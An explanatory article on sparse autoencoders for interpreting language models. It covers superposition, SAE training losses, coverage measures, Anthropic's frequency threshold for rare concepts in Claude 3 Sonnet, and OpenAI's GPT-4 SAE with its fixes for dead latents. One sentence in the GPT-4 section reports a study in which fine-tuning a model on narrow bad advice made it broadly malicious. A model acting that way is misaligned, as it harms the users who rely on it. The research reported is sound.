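# Sparse autoencoders for language models: how the scale of training data affects the concepts they recover

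## What a sparse autoencoder learns from text, and how coverage is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. An SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and nearly all latents are zero on any given token.

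Some latents are easy to name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge is a common subject, but the dictionary may have no latent for a rarer one. One possible reason is that the training text hardly mentioned that subject.

### More concepts than dimensions

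Researchers first looked for concepts in single neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron is active is not enough to tell which of these the input contains.

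The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) worked out in very small networks. Here, a feature is a direction in activation space that the language model uses for a concept. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere, and each active feature also produces a weak signal along several others.

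Elhage and colleagues' simplest case was a network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and at −0.81 on the two far directions. A ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset applied first can remove the positive readings on the neighbours. This works as long as features are rarely active together, which is why superposition helps only when features are sparse.

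These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. A recent review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents superposition, the idea that there are many more features than dimensions, as a hypothesis.

Neurons can also be hard to read without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models with activations so sparse that superposition disappeared, and the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on one input only, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, which gives a lower loss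 of ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that this method could not produce a language model whose neurons each have a single meaning, and turned to decomposing an ordinary model after training.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If only a few features are active on each token, then each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions. The task is to find a set of directions that can rebuild every activation in a large sample, using only a few for each. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this task as sparse dictionary learning, which researchers studied long before language models. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic algorithms and chose an SAE because it can handle very large datasets and is about as powerful as a layer of the language model itself. A stronger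 algorithm might extract directions that the model cannot access.

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into one number per latent:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder multiplies each number by that latent's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, with a fixed offset $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts $w$, $d$ and the offsets to make this loss small on average:

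$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which increases with every unit of latent activity and so drives most latents to zero. Templeton and colleagues used this version. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ prevents training from shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

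A small case shows the trade. Take an activation of three numbers, $x = (2.0,\ 2.5,\ 1.0)$, an SAE with five latents, and no offset. Suppose the encoder puts latent A at 3.0, latent B at 1.0, latent C at 0.2 and the other two at zero. If their directions are A = (0.6, 0.8, 0), B = (0, 0, 1) and C = (1, 0, 0), the decoder returns

$$3.0\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1.0\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) + 0.2\,(1,\ 0,\ 0) = (2.0,\ 2.4,\ 1.0)$$

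The squared error is 0.01 and the total latent activity is 4.2. Without latent C, the reconstruction is (1.8, 2.4, 1.0), the error rises to 0.05 and the activity falls to 4.0. Keeping C gives a lower loss when λ = 0.1 (0.43 against 0.45), but dropping it gives a lower loss when λ = 0.5 (2.05 against 2.11).

The L1 penalty also shrinks every active latent slightly. For a single latent whose correct strength is $a$, the loss $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so at λ = 0.5 a strength of 3.0 comes out as 2.75. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty. Its TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. With k = 2, it keeps A and B in the example above. Researchers can then set L0, the average number of latents active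 on a token, directly instead of running trials with different values of λ. Gao and colleagues also found that TopK reconstructs better than ReLU at the same sparsity. Two related designs recur in later work. BatchTopK averages the limit over a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than k latents and others fewer, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a latent stays at zero.

Neither loss measures whether the latents correspond to concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), treats this as a basic limit on what training can guarantee. The objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so whether the latents match the model's own features has to be tested separately.

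### From text to training examples

To make training data, a researcher runs the language model over a large body of text and keeps the activations from one layer, with each token giving one example. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a typical training recipe. The team shuffles the activations, so that a batch does not fill up with neighbouring tokens from one document, and rescales them all by a single constant. It then trains on batches of 2,048 or 4,096 examples, with 200,000 steps as a reasonable default, which comes to about 820 million examples at the larger batch size. The weight λ rises from zero to its full value over the first 5% of the steps, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%.

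Activations take up far more room than the text they come from. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each fills about 8 kilobytes, so a billion such vectors fill about 8 terabytes. Some teams therefore never store the full set. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) stream text through the model and hold the activations in a temporary buffer. They draw batches from the buffer, use each drawn activation once and refill the buffer with activations from new text. Other teams store one set and train several SAEs on it, sometimes passing over it many times.

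"Scale" can therefore refer to three different quantities:

- *Dictionary width* is the number of latents, and it limits how many directions the SAE can hold.
- The *token budget* is the total number of activations shown in training, repeats included. It measures how much adjustment the latents have had.
- *Unique activations* are the different activations shown, repeats not counted. They measure how much of the variety of text the sample takes in.

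A training run that passes four times over 250 million stored activations has a token budget of 1 billion but only 250 million unique activations. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) distinguishes the two numbers because repeating stored activations gives training more chances to fit the features in the sample but cannot add features missing from it.

The three quantities often increase together. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to its width times the number of training steps, and labs with more compute tend to increase both. Templeton and colleagues used each activation once, so for their SAEs the token budget equals the number of unique activations. We cannot tell from comparing two such runs which of the three quantities made the difference.

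### The chance of missing a rare concept

Koriagin and colleagues motivate their work with a short calculation. Suppose a concept occurs on any given token with probability $p$, and the sample consists of $U$ independent tokens. The probability that the whole sample misses the concept is

$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is small, and it shows that only the product $pU$ matters, which is the expected number of occurrences. For a concept seen once per billion tokens, $p$ is $10^{-9}$. A sample of 500 million tokens misses it with probability $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. A sample of 8 billion, the number that Bricken and colleagues used, misses it with probability $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. The same formula gives the other entries here:

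| The concept occurs once per | 50 million tokens | 500 million | 8 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 0.61 | 0.007 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.0003 | under 0.0001 |
| 10 billion tokens | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Real tokens are not independent. An article about an obscure chemist may name her ten times, and the next million articles may not name her at all. If a once-per-billion concept always comes in bursts of ten, then 8 billion consecutive tokens contain 0.8 bursts on average, and the chance of missing the concept is $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45, compared with the 0.0003 that the formula gives by assuming independence. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents makes the sample closer to independent than taking every token from a few documents. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge the correlation, and they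 offer the formula as a reason to run their experiment, not as a guarantee of how much data is enough.

A concept must appear in the sample before an SAE can learn a latent for it, but appearing there is not sufficient. One occurrence may be too few to determine the latent's direction and threshold. Suppose, for example, that a latent needs ten occurrences. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens will appear eight times on average in 8 billion independent tokens, and the chance that it appears ten or more times is only about 0.28. A dedicated latent would also reduce the loss very little, because it would improve the reconstruction of only one token in a billion, and a latent for a more common concept will nearly always reduce the loss more. The number of latents therefore matters as well as the amount of data. Templeton and colleagues found that in Claude 3 Sonnet, rarer concepts gained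 latents as the number of working latents grew.

Other factors can prevent recovery even when the data are adequate. Lamsiyah and colleagues list the structure of the representation, how the SAE allocates its active latents, and encoder errors as bottlenecks separate from training data coverage. They cite a synthetic experiment with 128 known features in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but 23.4% at k = 50. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence on its own that the training text was too small.

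The usual test for latents that have stopped firing during training can misclassify those that represent rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both count a latent as dead if it does not fire in 10 million tokens. A latent that responded perfectly to a concept appearing once per billion tokens would be counted as dead about 99% of the time.

### The measures

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Most of these measures cannot detect when a rare concept is missing.

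**Explained variance** (EV) is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and the sums run over a test set kept out of training. Koriagin and colleagues use a test set of 1 million tokens. It has about one chance in a thousand of containing a given once-per-billion concept, so the lack of a latent for that concept would almost never touch the score. High EV does not guarantee useful latents either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly, simply by having a latent for every possible activation, and would explain nothing. A close relative, *loss recovered*, puts the reconstruction back into the running language model and measures how well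 the model still predicts the next token, on a scale from 0 (the activation replaced by zeros) to 1 (the original activation). It too is an average over ordinary text.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept the researcher has chosen. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), now the standard suite of SAE tests, picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on them. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes the score at k = 1 as the accuracy of the single best latent. Gao and colleagues used a similar test with 61 yes-or-no tasks, and noted that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Probing could reveal that a rare concept is missing if labelled examples of it existed, but the standard tasks cover common attributes such as sentiment, language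 or profession. A good score also doesn't prove that the concept has a dedicated latent, since a broader one may separate the test examples well enough.

In **automated interpretability scoring**, one language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it. A judge model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every "stop" achieved a high score under an earlier method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) explains that SAEBench applies the procedure to randomly chosen latents. The score therefore measures only latents in the dictionary and does not account for concepts that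 have no latent.

Chanin also measured how much these scores vary when the same SAE is retested with different random seeds. On one widely used SAE, two single-run scores had to differ by 0.035 on SAEBench's one-latent probing, and by 0.016 on automated interpretability, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. On a variant of one-latent probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the standard five, a difference of 0.004 was enough. Gains from more training data can easily be too small for the first two tests to detect reliably.

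The **absorption score** measures a failure of general latents to activate where they should. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use one fewer active latent by having its "pig" latent also carry the information "mammal". The "mammal" latent then does not activate on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues test for this with spelling. They find the main latents for a concept such as "starts with S", then look for words on which those latents fail and others supply the missing information. A lower score is better. The test covers 26 very common concepts and does not measure whether rare ones are missing. A missing rare concept could even improve the score, because there would be no specific latent to take over cases from the general one.

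**One-to-one matching** compares two SAEs with each other. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the total cosine similarity of their directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is as high as possible. Ghosh and colleagues do this separately for encoder and decoder directions and check whether the two pairings agree. They warn that agreement is weak evidence, since the best available partner may still be a poor one, so they also count how many pairs are strongly aligned. Matching can show that a small-data SAE lacks latents that a large-data SAE has, but it doesn't identify the concepts those latents represent or detect concepts that both SAEs lack.

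**Concept coverage** is the share of concepts on a stated list that have a dedicated latent in the SAE. It is the best measure for finding rare gaps. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token and had the model write an explanation of each. A human rater then judged whether any explanation named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. A latent for mid-twentieth-century physicists did not count as covering Feynman, but one for such physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", narrowly qualified. By this test, their widest SAE had latents for about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

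The result depends on the list, the generated explanations and how strict the rater is. It also counts only dedicated latents. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City, so an SAE with no latent for the city could still reconstruct the activation correctly.

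## Claude 3 Sonnet: how rare a concept can be and still get its own latent

Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet linked how often a concept appears in text to how wide a dictionary must be to hold a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues published the study online in May 2024 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. Eight months before the first version, the team had found readable latents in a one-layer transformer. A major concern then was that the method might not work on the much larger models that companies sell, so the team tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet.

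### Three dictionaries for one layer

The activations came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the model's internal MLP layers, so an SAE trained on it takes less compute to train. Templeton and colleagues also expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. The SAEs' training data resembled parts of Claude's own training data, but it included no images and none of the conversation-style text that Anthropic uses to finetune the model.

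The team trained three SAEs, which it calls 1M, 4M and 34M after their approximate widths. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The unexplained remainder does not measure how many concepts are missing, because the L1 penalty also adds error by shrinking the latents that do fire. The runs differed most in how many latents still worked at the end (the last column is arithmetic from the other two):

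| SAE | Latents | Dead share | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

Multiplying the width by 32 therefore multiplied the number of alive latents by only about 11. The team expected better training methods to reduce the share of dead latents. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that fewer than 1% of the latents in its SAEs were dead, so the problem seems to have grown with the scale of the new runs. Within weeks, Gao and colleagues described a way to train very wide SAEs with very few dead latents.

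### Dividing compute between latents and text

Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues used each activation only once, so with fixed compute, doubling the number of latents halves the amount of text the autoencoder is trained on.

To decide how to divide compute between width and training steps, the team trained many smaller SAEs with different combinations of the two and found which reached the lowest training loss at each compute budget. This lowest loss fell roughly as a power of compute. The best width and number of steps both rose as powers of compute, with width rising somewhat faster. The team warned that this might change at larger budgets.

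If the best width (the number of latents) grows somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, a larger compute budget leaves less text per latent. Suppose, for illustration, that the best number of steps grows as the 0.8 power of the best width. A budget 100 times larger then allows about 13 times as many latents and 7.7 times as much text, so the amount of text per latent falls by about 40%.

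The recipe minimizes training loss, which is a poor guide to coverage of rare concepts. Anthropic had noted cases where training twice as long with half as many latents changed both the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1%. Two dictionaries can therefore have almost the same loss even when one is twice as wide as the other. If the same share of latents stays alive in both, the frequency rule described below implies that the wider one has latents for concepts half as common. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a useful proxy but have little confidence that it is the best one.

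The compute analysis also set the number of training steps for the 34M run, but the team did not publish that number, so the amount of text used to train the widest dictionary is unknown. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) gives some idea of how much data the team could handle. By the time of the single-layer study, the team already had 100 billion activations at 1 kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. Shuffling them had become a serious bottleneck because the team had split the work into jobs that each had to read the entire dataset, which eventually took days.

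To shuffle a dataset too large for memory, the team has each job read only its own slice, shuffle it and distribute it across many files. The first file from every job goes into the first part of the final order, the second file into the second part, and so on. The team then shuffles each part in memory, repeating the procedure on any part that is still too large. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job and 100 files, three passes can shuffle a petabyte, ten times what the team had in 2023. Data handling probably did not limit the 34M run.

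### Which concepts had a latent

The evidence on rare concepts comes from the coverage test described earlier, in which a human rater reads machine-written explanations of the five latents most active at the end of a phrase naming the concept. The test can miss a latent that exists. For example, the latent for a London borough might rank sixth, fire on an earlier token of a long name, or have a vague explanation such as "places in London". The test is therefore more likely to undercount coverage than to overcount it, unless the rater is lenient.

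With the 34M SAE, 60% of boroughs passed, or roughly 19 of 32. Claude could name tens of individual streets in many boroughs, which is far more detail than the SAE recovered. Templeton and colleagues inferred that the model contains many more features than they had found, and that wider SAEs might recover them.

To see why some concepts have a latent and others don't, the team looked at how often each one appears in the SAE's training text. Chemical elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, while those it mentions rarely or never did not. The team then repeated the test on elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts that ranged from common to rare and had one-word names with few other meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in a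 stand-in for the training text.

In all four categories, wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which latents began to appear was similar from one category to the next. The team summarized each SAE by the frequency at which a concept becomes more likely than not to have a latent. In every run, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. If $f$ is the frequency of a concept per token and $N$ is the number of alive latents, then

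$$P(\text{dedicated latent}) \approx 50\% \quad \text{when} \quad f \cdot N \text{ is slightly below } 1$$

The threshold is therefore near one mention in a million tokens for the 1M SAE and near one in 12 million for the 34M SAE, which has 12 million alive latents. When the team plotted coverage against $f \cdot N$ instead of $f$, the curves for the three SAEs roughly matched, forming a single S shape. The number of alive latents thus accounts for most of the difference between the runs. Using total width instead would make the estimated threshold for the 34M SAE about three times too low.

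With at most 300 active latents per token and 12 million alive latents, the average alive latent fires at most about once in 40,000 tokens. A concept at the threshold is mentioned once in 12 million tokens, about 300 times less often. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since a latent for a city can also fire on text that describes the city without naming it, but concepts at the threshold are still among the rarest in the dictionary.

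Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern may come from Zipf's law, which holds that the $n$th most common item occurs about $1/n$ times as often as the most common one. If training assigned the $N$ latents to the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept with a latent would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$, and doubling the number of latents would halve the threshold. Zipf's law does not explain why the threshold should be so close to $1/N$ itself, rather than ten times higher or lower, and how close it is depends on how one counts mentions.

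The count of live latents in the 34M SAE may be too low, because the test for dead latents uses only 10 million tokens. A concept at that SAE's threshold appears less than once in that much text on average, so a latent that fired only on mentions of it would have about a 43% chance of never firing during the test. Some of the 22 million "dead" latents may therefore represent very rare concepts, in which case the true value of $N$ is above 12 million. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because the same rule holds for the 1M SAE, where a concept at the threshold would appear about ten times in the test.

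### The cost of a once-in-a-billion concept

Templeton and colleagues conclude that, if the rule continues to hold, an SAE would need about a billion alive latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is 83 times as many as their widest SAE has. For a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the encoder and decoder of such an SAE would have about 8 trillion parameters in total.

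The same reasoning gives an estimate of the data. The team supposes that an SAE must see a concept some fixed number of times, $k$, before it learns a latent for it. A concept at the threshold appears once in about $N$ tokens, so the SAE needs about

$$T = k \cdot N$$

tokens of text. Data then grows in proportion to the number of latents. Since compute grows with latents times tokens, it grows as

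$$N \cdot T = k \cdot N^2$$

Going from 12 million to 1 billion alive latents would multiply the compute by about 7,000 (83 squared). This figure is calculated from the team's assumptions, but the team did not publish it as an estimate.

Nobody has measured $k$ for these SAEs. Under Anthropic's default recipe of 200,000 steps with 4,096 examples each, a concept at the 34M threshold would appear about 68 times, though the actual run may have been much longer. If 68 were enough, an SAE with a billion alive latents would need about 68 billion tokens. That is less than the 100 billion activations the team had already stored in 2023, although those activations were smaller and came from a small model. On these numbers, enough text could be obtained, and most of the difficulty would be in comparing each token with 83 times as many latents.

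The factor of 7,000 is sensitive to both of its assumptions. If data grew only as the 0.8 power of width, as in the invented example above, the factor would be about 2,900. Dead latents could instead make it larger. Between the 4M and 34M SAEs, an eightfold increase in width gave only 4.3 times as many alive latents. If that trend continued, reaching a billion alive latents would take an SAE about 540 times as wide as the 34M one, and compute would grow about 45,000-fold. Two data points are weak evidence for a trend, but the estimate suggests that preventing dead latents would greatly reduce the compute needed.

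Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They wrote that recovering all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude had taken. They saw two ways to reduce the compute needed. One is to use less compute per latent, for example with a mixture of experts, which splits a network into parts and runs only a few of them on each input. The other is to learn a latent from fewer examples.

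For the second, Anthropic had already proposed "attribution" SAEs. An ordinary SAE is trained only on activations, so it treats a large component the same way whether or not the language model later uses it. Attribution SAEs also use gradients, which estimate how much each part of an activation affects the model's next-token prediction, and are trained to explain those effects with few latents as well. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting latents looked about as good as ordinary ones, but the team did not consider this conclusive.

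In a July 2024 research note from Anthropic, Chris Olah, who guided the research, separately estimated how many features the SAE had missed. It had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least 100 times as many features as the SAE had found. By the square law, 100 times as many latents would require 10,000 times the compute. Olah compared the rarest features to dark matter because they may be the vast majority of features and yet remain unrecoverable unless the methods become far more efficient.

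His estimate counts the things Claude has learned about, but Claude may use fewer features than that to represent them. If it represents a coffee shop by combining broader features, as in the New York City example above, there is no separate feature for an SAE of any width to find.

### What the threshold rests on

The main weakness of the rule is that it doesn't separate an element's frequency in Claude's training text from its frequency in the SAE's. The SAE was trained on Claude's activations on text very similar to Claude's own training text, so an element that is rare in one is rare in the other. If an element has no latent, the SAE may have seen too few examples of it, and more SAE data would then help. Alternatively, Claude's training text may have contained too little about the element for Claude to form a distinct feature, and then no amount of SAE data would help. Both explanations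 predict the same curves, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish them with their data.

Claude can name the boroughs that have no latent, which is some evidence that Claude's own training doesn't explain every missing latent. But this shows only that the model has the information, which it may represent with several features at once.

A better test changes the SAE's training text and leaves the language model alone. Anthropic described one such test in a September 2024 note. The 34M SAE had few latents specific to biological weapons, so the team added synthetic text about the topic to the SAE's training mix. The new SAE had latents that were more specific to the topic. Claude was unchanged, so at least for this topic, frequency in the SAE's own training text matters. The team asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. It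 also covers only one topic and gives no curve, so it cannot show how much of the original threshold came from the SAE's data and how much from the language model.

The effects of width and data are similarly hard to separate. The team varied the number of latents and the number of training steps separately for the compute analysis, but reports the coverage test only for the three large SAEs. The paper doesn't compare coverage between runs with the same width and different amounts of text. Researchers also can't set the number of alive latents in advance and can only measure it after training. More text might have kept more of the 34 million latents alive, in which case part of the apparent effect of dictionary size would be an effect of data.

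The frequency counts are rough too. Templeton and colleagues note that a text search gives false positives for an element such as lead. The search also requires a space on both sides of the name, so it misses mentions followed by a comma or full stop. And latents respond to much more than the English name. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on pictures of the bridge, and it fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages such as Korean and Greek. The SAE could therefore have learned from many more examples than the search counted. If the counts are off by about the same factor for every concept, the threshold would still halve when the number of alive latents doubles, but the figure of one mention in 12 million tokens would be wrong.

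The explanations may be least reliable for the rarest concepts. Anthropic says it draws the example texts in its displays of latents from 100 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens would appear about eight times in such a sample, and one that occurs once in a billion would have about a 10% chance of appearing. If the written explanations relied on the same sample, Claude would have had few or no examples for the rarest latents, and some of those latents would have failed the test even though they existed.

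A concept's latent also may not fire every time the concept comes up. Anthropic later tested this for four concepts whose latents the original study had featured, by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick out relevant passages from 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each. These snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, contained too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure anything. For the other three concepts, which included brain sciences and transit infrastructure, the latent did not match the concept perfectly. The researchers saw some evidence that several latents split a broad topic between them, but were unsure whether this explains all the gaps.

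The rule also comes only from concepts that a single word can identify. No word reliably appears wherever there is sarcasm or deception, so the same method cannot place these concepts on the curve. The number of examples of an abstract concept may have little to do with how often any particular word occurs.

### Later work on rare concepts

A later paper, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), starts from the premise that ordinary SAEs represent rare concepts poorly. It proposes specialized SAEs to divide the dictionary more evenly between rare and common concepts.

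*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a collection of bird photographs in which people have labelled attributes such as the colour of the underparts. Very few of the birds have purple underparts. The researchers looked up the latent that best matched this attribute, but none of the four images they retrieved for it showed purple underparts. They attribute the failure to too little training signal for a dedicated latent. This is a single case, but here the researchers had labels for the concept and did not need to search for its name.

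A measure of coverage could improve with dictionary width even if the SAE had learned nothing. In the bird study, researchers scored how well latents matched the labelled concepts. The scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily as the width went from 128 to 4,096 latents, because a larger set of random directions is more likely to contain a good match. The test on Claude 3 Sonnet is less exposed to this problem because it uses five latents per concept at every width, and one of the explanations has to name the concept. However, Templeton and colleagues describe no untrained control, so the size of any such effect in their results is unknown.

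*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) offers some theory relevant to the assumption that an SAE needs a fixed number of examples. It considers a single feature that is active with probability $\rho$. The gradient that adjusts the feature's decoder direction, averaged over all inputs, is proportional to $\rho$, so under plain gradient descent the SAE learns a feature that is 1,000 times rarer than another about 1,000 times more slowly. Anthropic's SAEs used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so the slowdown for rare features was probably smaller.

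The paper's method, BeFOND, rescales the updates so that the factor $\rho$ cancels out. The researchers test it on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, using an SAE with the same number of latents. This SAE is wide enough in principle to represent every feature, so any feature it misses is a failure of learning. They score the rarest quarter of the features separately and report that BeFOND learns rare features better.

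If this carries over to language models, $k$ depends partly on the optimizer, and a better optimizer could learn a latent from fewer examples. Every SAE would then need less compute to reach a given level of coverage. Compute would fall by the same factor at 12 million latents as at 1 billion, so the square law would still hold, and the larger SAE would still need about 7,000 times as much compute as the smaller one.

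## GPT-4: 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens

Anthropic did not publish how much text its widest dictionary was trained on, but OpenAI did for a run of similar size. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per latent. This appears to be the largest SAE run by training compute (width times tokens) among those with a published token count.

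Another OpenAI run trained a smaller SAE on more text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it malicious in general. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on 136 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4. That is about 65,000 tokens per latent, but the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens is less than half that of the GPT-4 run.

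The 40 billion training tokens may include repeated data, and Gao and colleagues do not say how many of the activations were distinct. They trained some comparison SAEs on GPT-2 small, a much smaller language model from 2019, with eight passes over the same 6.4 billion tokens. The estimates below of how often a concept appeared in the GPT-4 run assume that no data was repeated.

The activations came from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Gao and colleagues expected that layer to hold many features without being specialized for predicting the next token. GPT-4 processed the text in 64-token pieces, which they warn may be too short to show its most interesting behaviour. Training on more pieces of that length would not recover a concept that only becomes active after several pages of text.

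### Keeping latents alive

In a TopK SAE, each token adjusts only the k latents it activates, so a latent that never ranks among the top k never changes. As the other latents keep improving, that latent becomes even less likely to be selected.

A dead latent still uses compute, because the encoder has to score every latent on every token to find the k largest. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code that skips the inactive latents in all other steps, which in theory cuts the work by up to a factor of six. Scoring then makes up much of the remaining work, and it takes as much compute for a dead latent as for a live one. The dead latent also learns nothing from the training data. In tests without measures to prevent dead latents, up to 90% of latents died, so up to nine-tenths of the scoring was spent on latents that never fired.

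The team found that two changes together account for most of the improvement. One is to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent detects the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Training can then move the two apart. For example, suppose an activation $x$ of length 1 has a component of 0.5 along a latent's decoder direction $d$. If the latent fires at 0.5, it adds $0.5d$ to the reconstruction, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.75. If the encoder direction were unrelated to $d$, the latent might fire at 0.5 on an activation at right angles to $d$. The error would then rise to 1.25, and training would push the latent to stop firing.

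The other change is an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which trains dead latents on whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct. The SAE flags a latent as dead once it has gone about 10 million tokens without firing. On each token, it then takes the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the remaining error $e = x - \hat{x}$. The full loss is

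$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. A dead latent now moves towards something that the dictionary lacks, and if it gets close enough, it starts to rank among the top k and comes back to life. AuxK adds about 10% to the compute.

With both changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead, leaving about 14.9 million alive. Anthropic's 34M SAE had about 12 million alive latents despite being twice as wide. The two runs differ in language model, layer and type of SAE, so these changes may not explain the whole difference. Other labs have adopted the matching start. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) credit Gao's team for it when describing their SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models.

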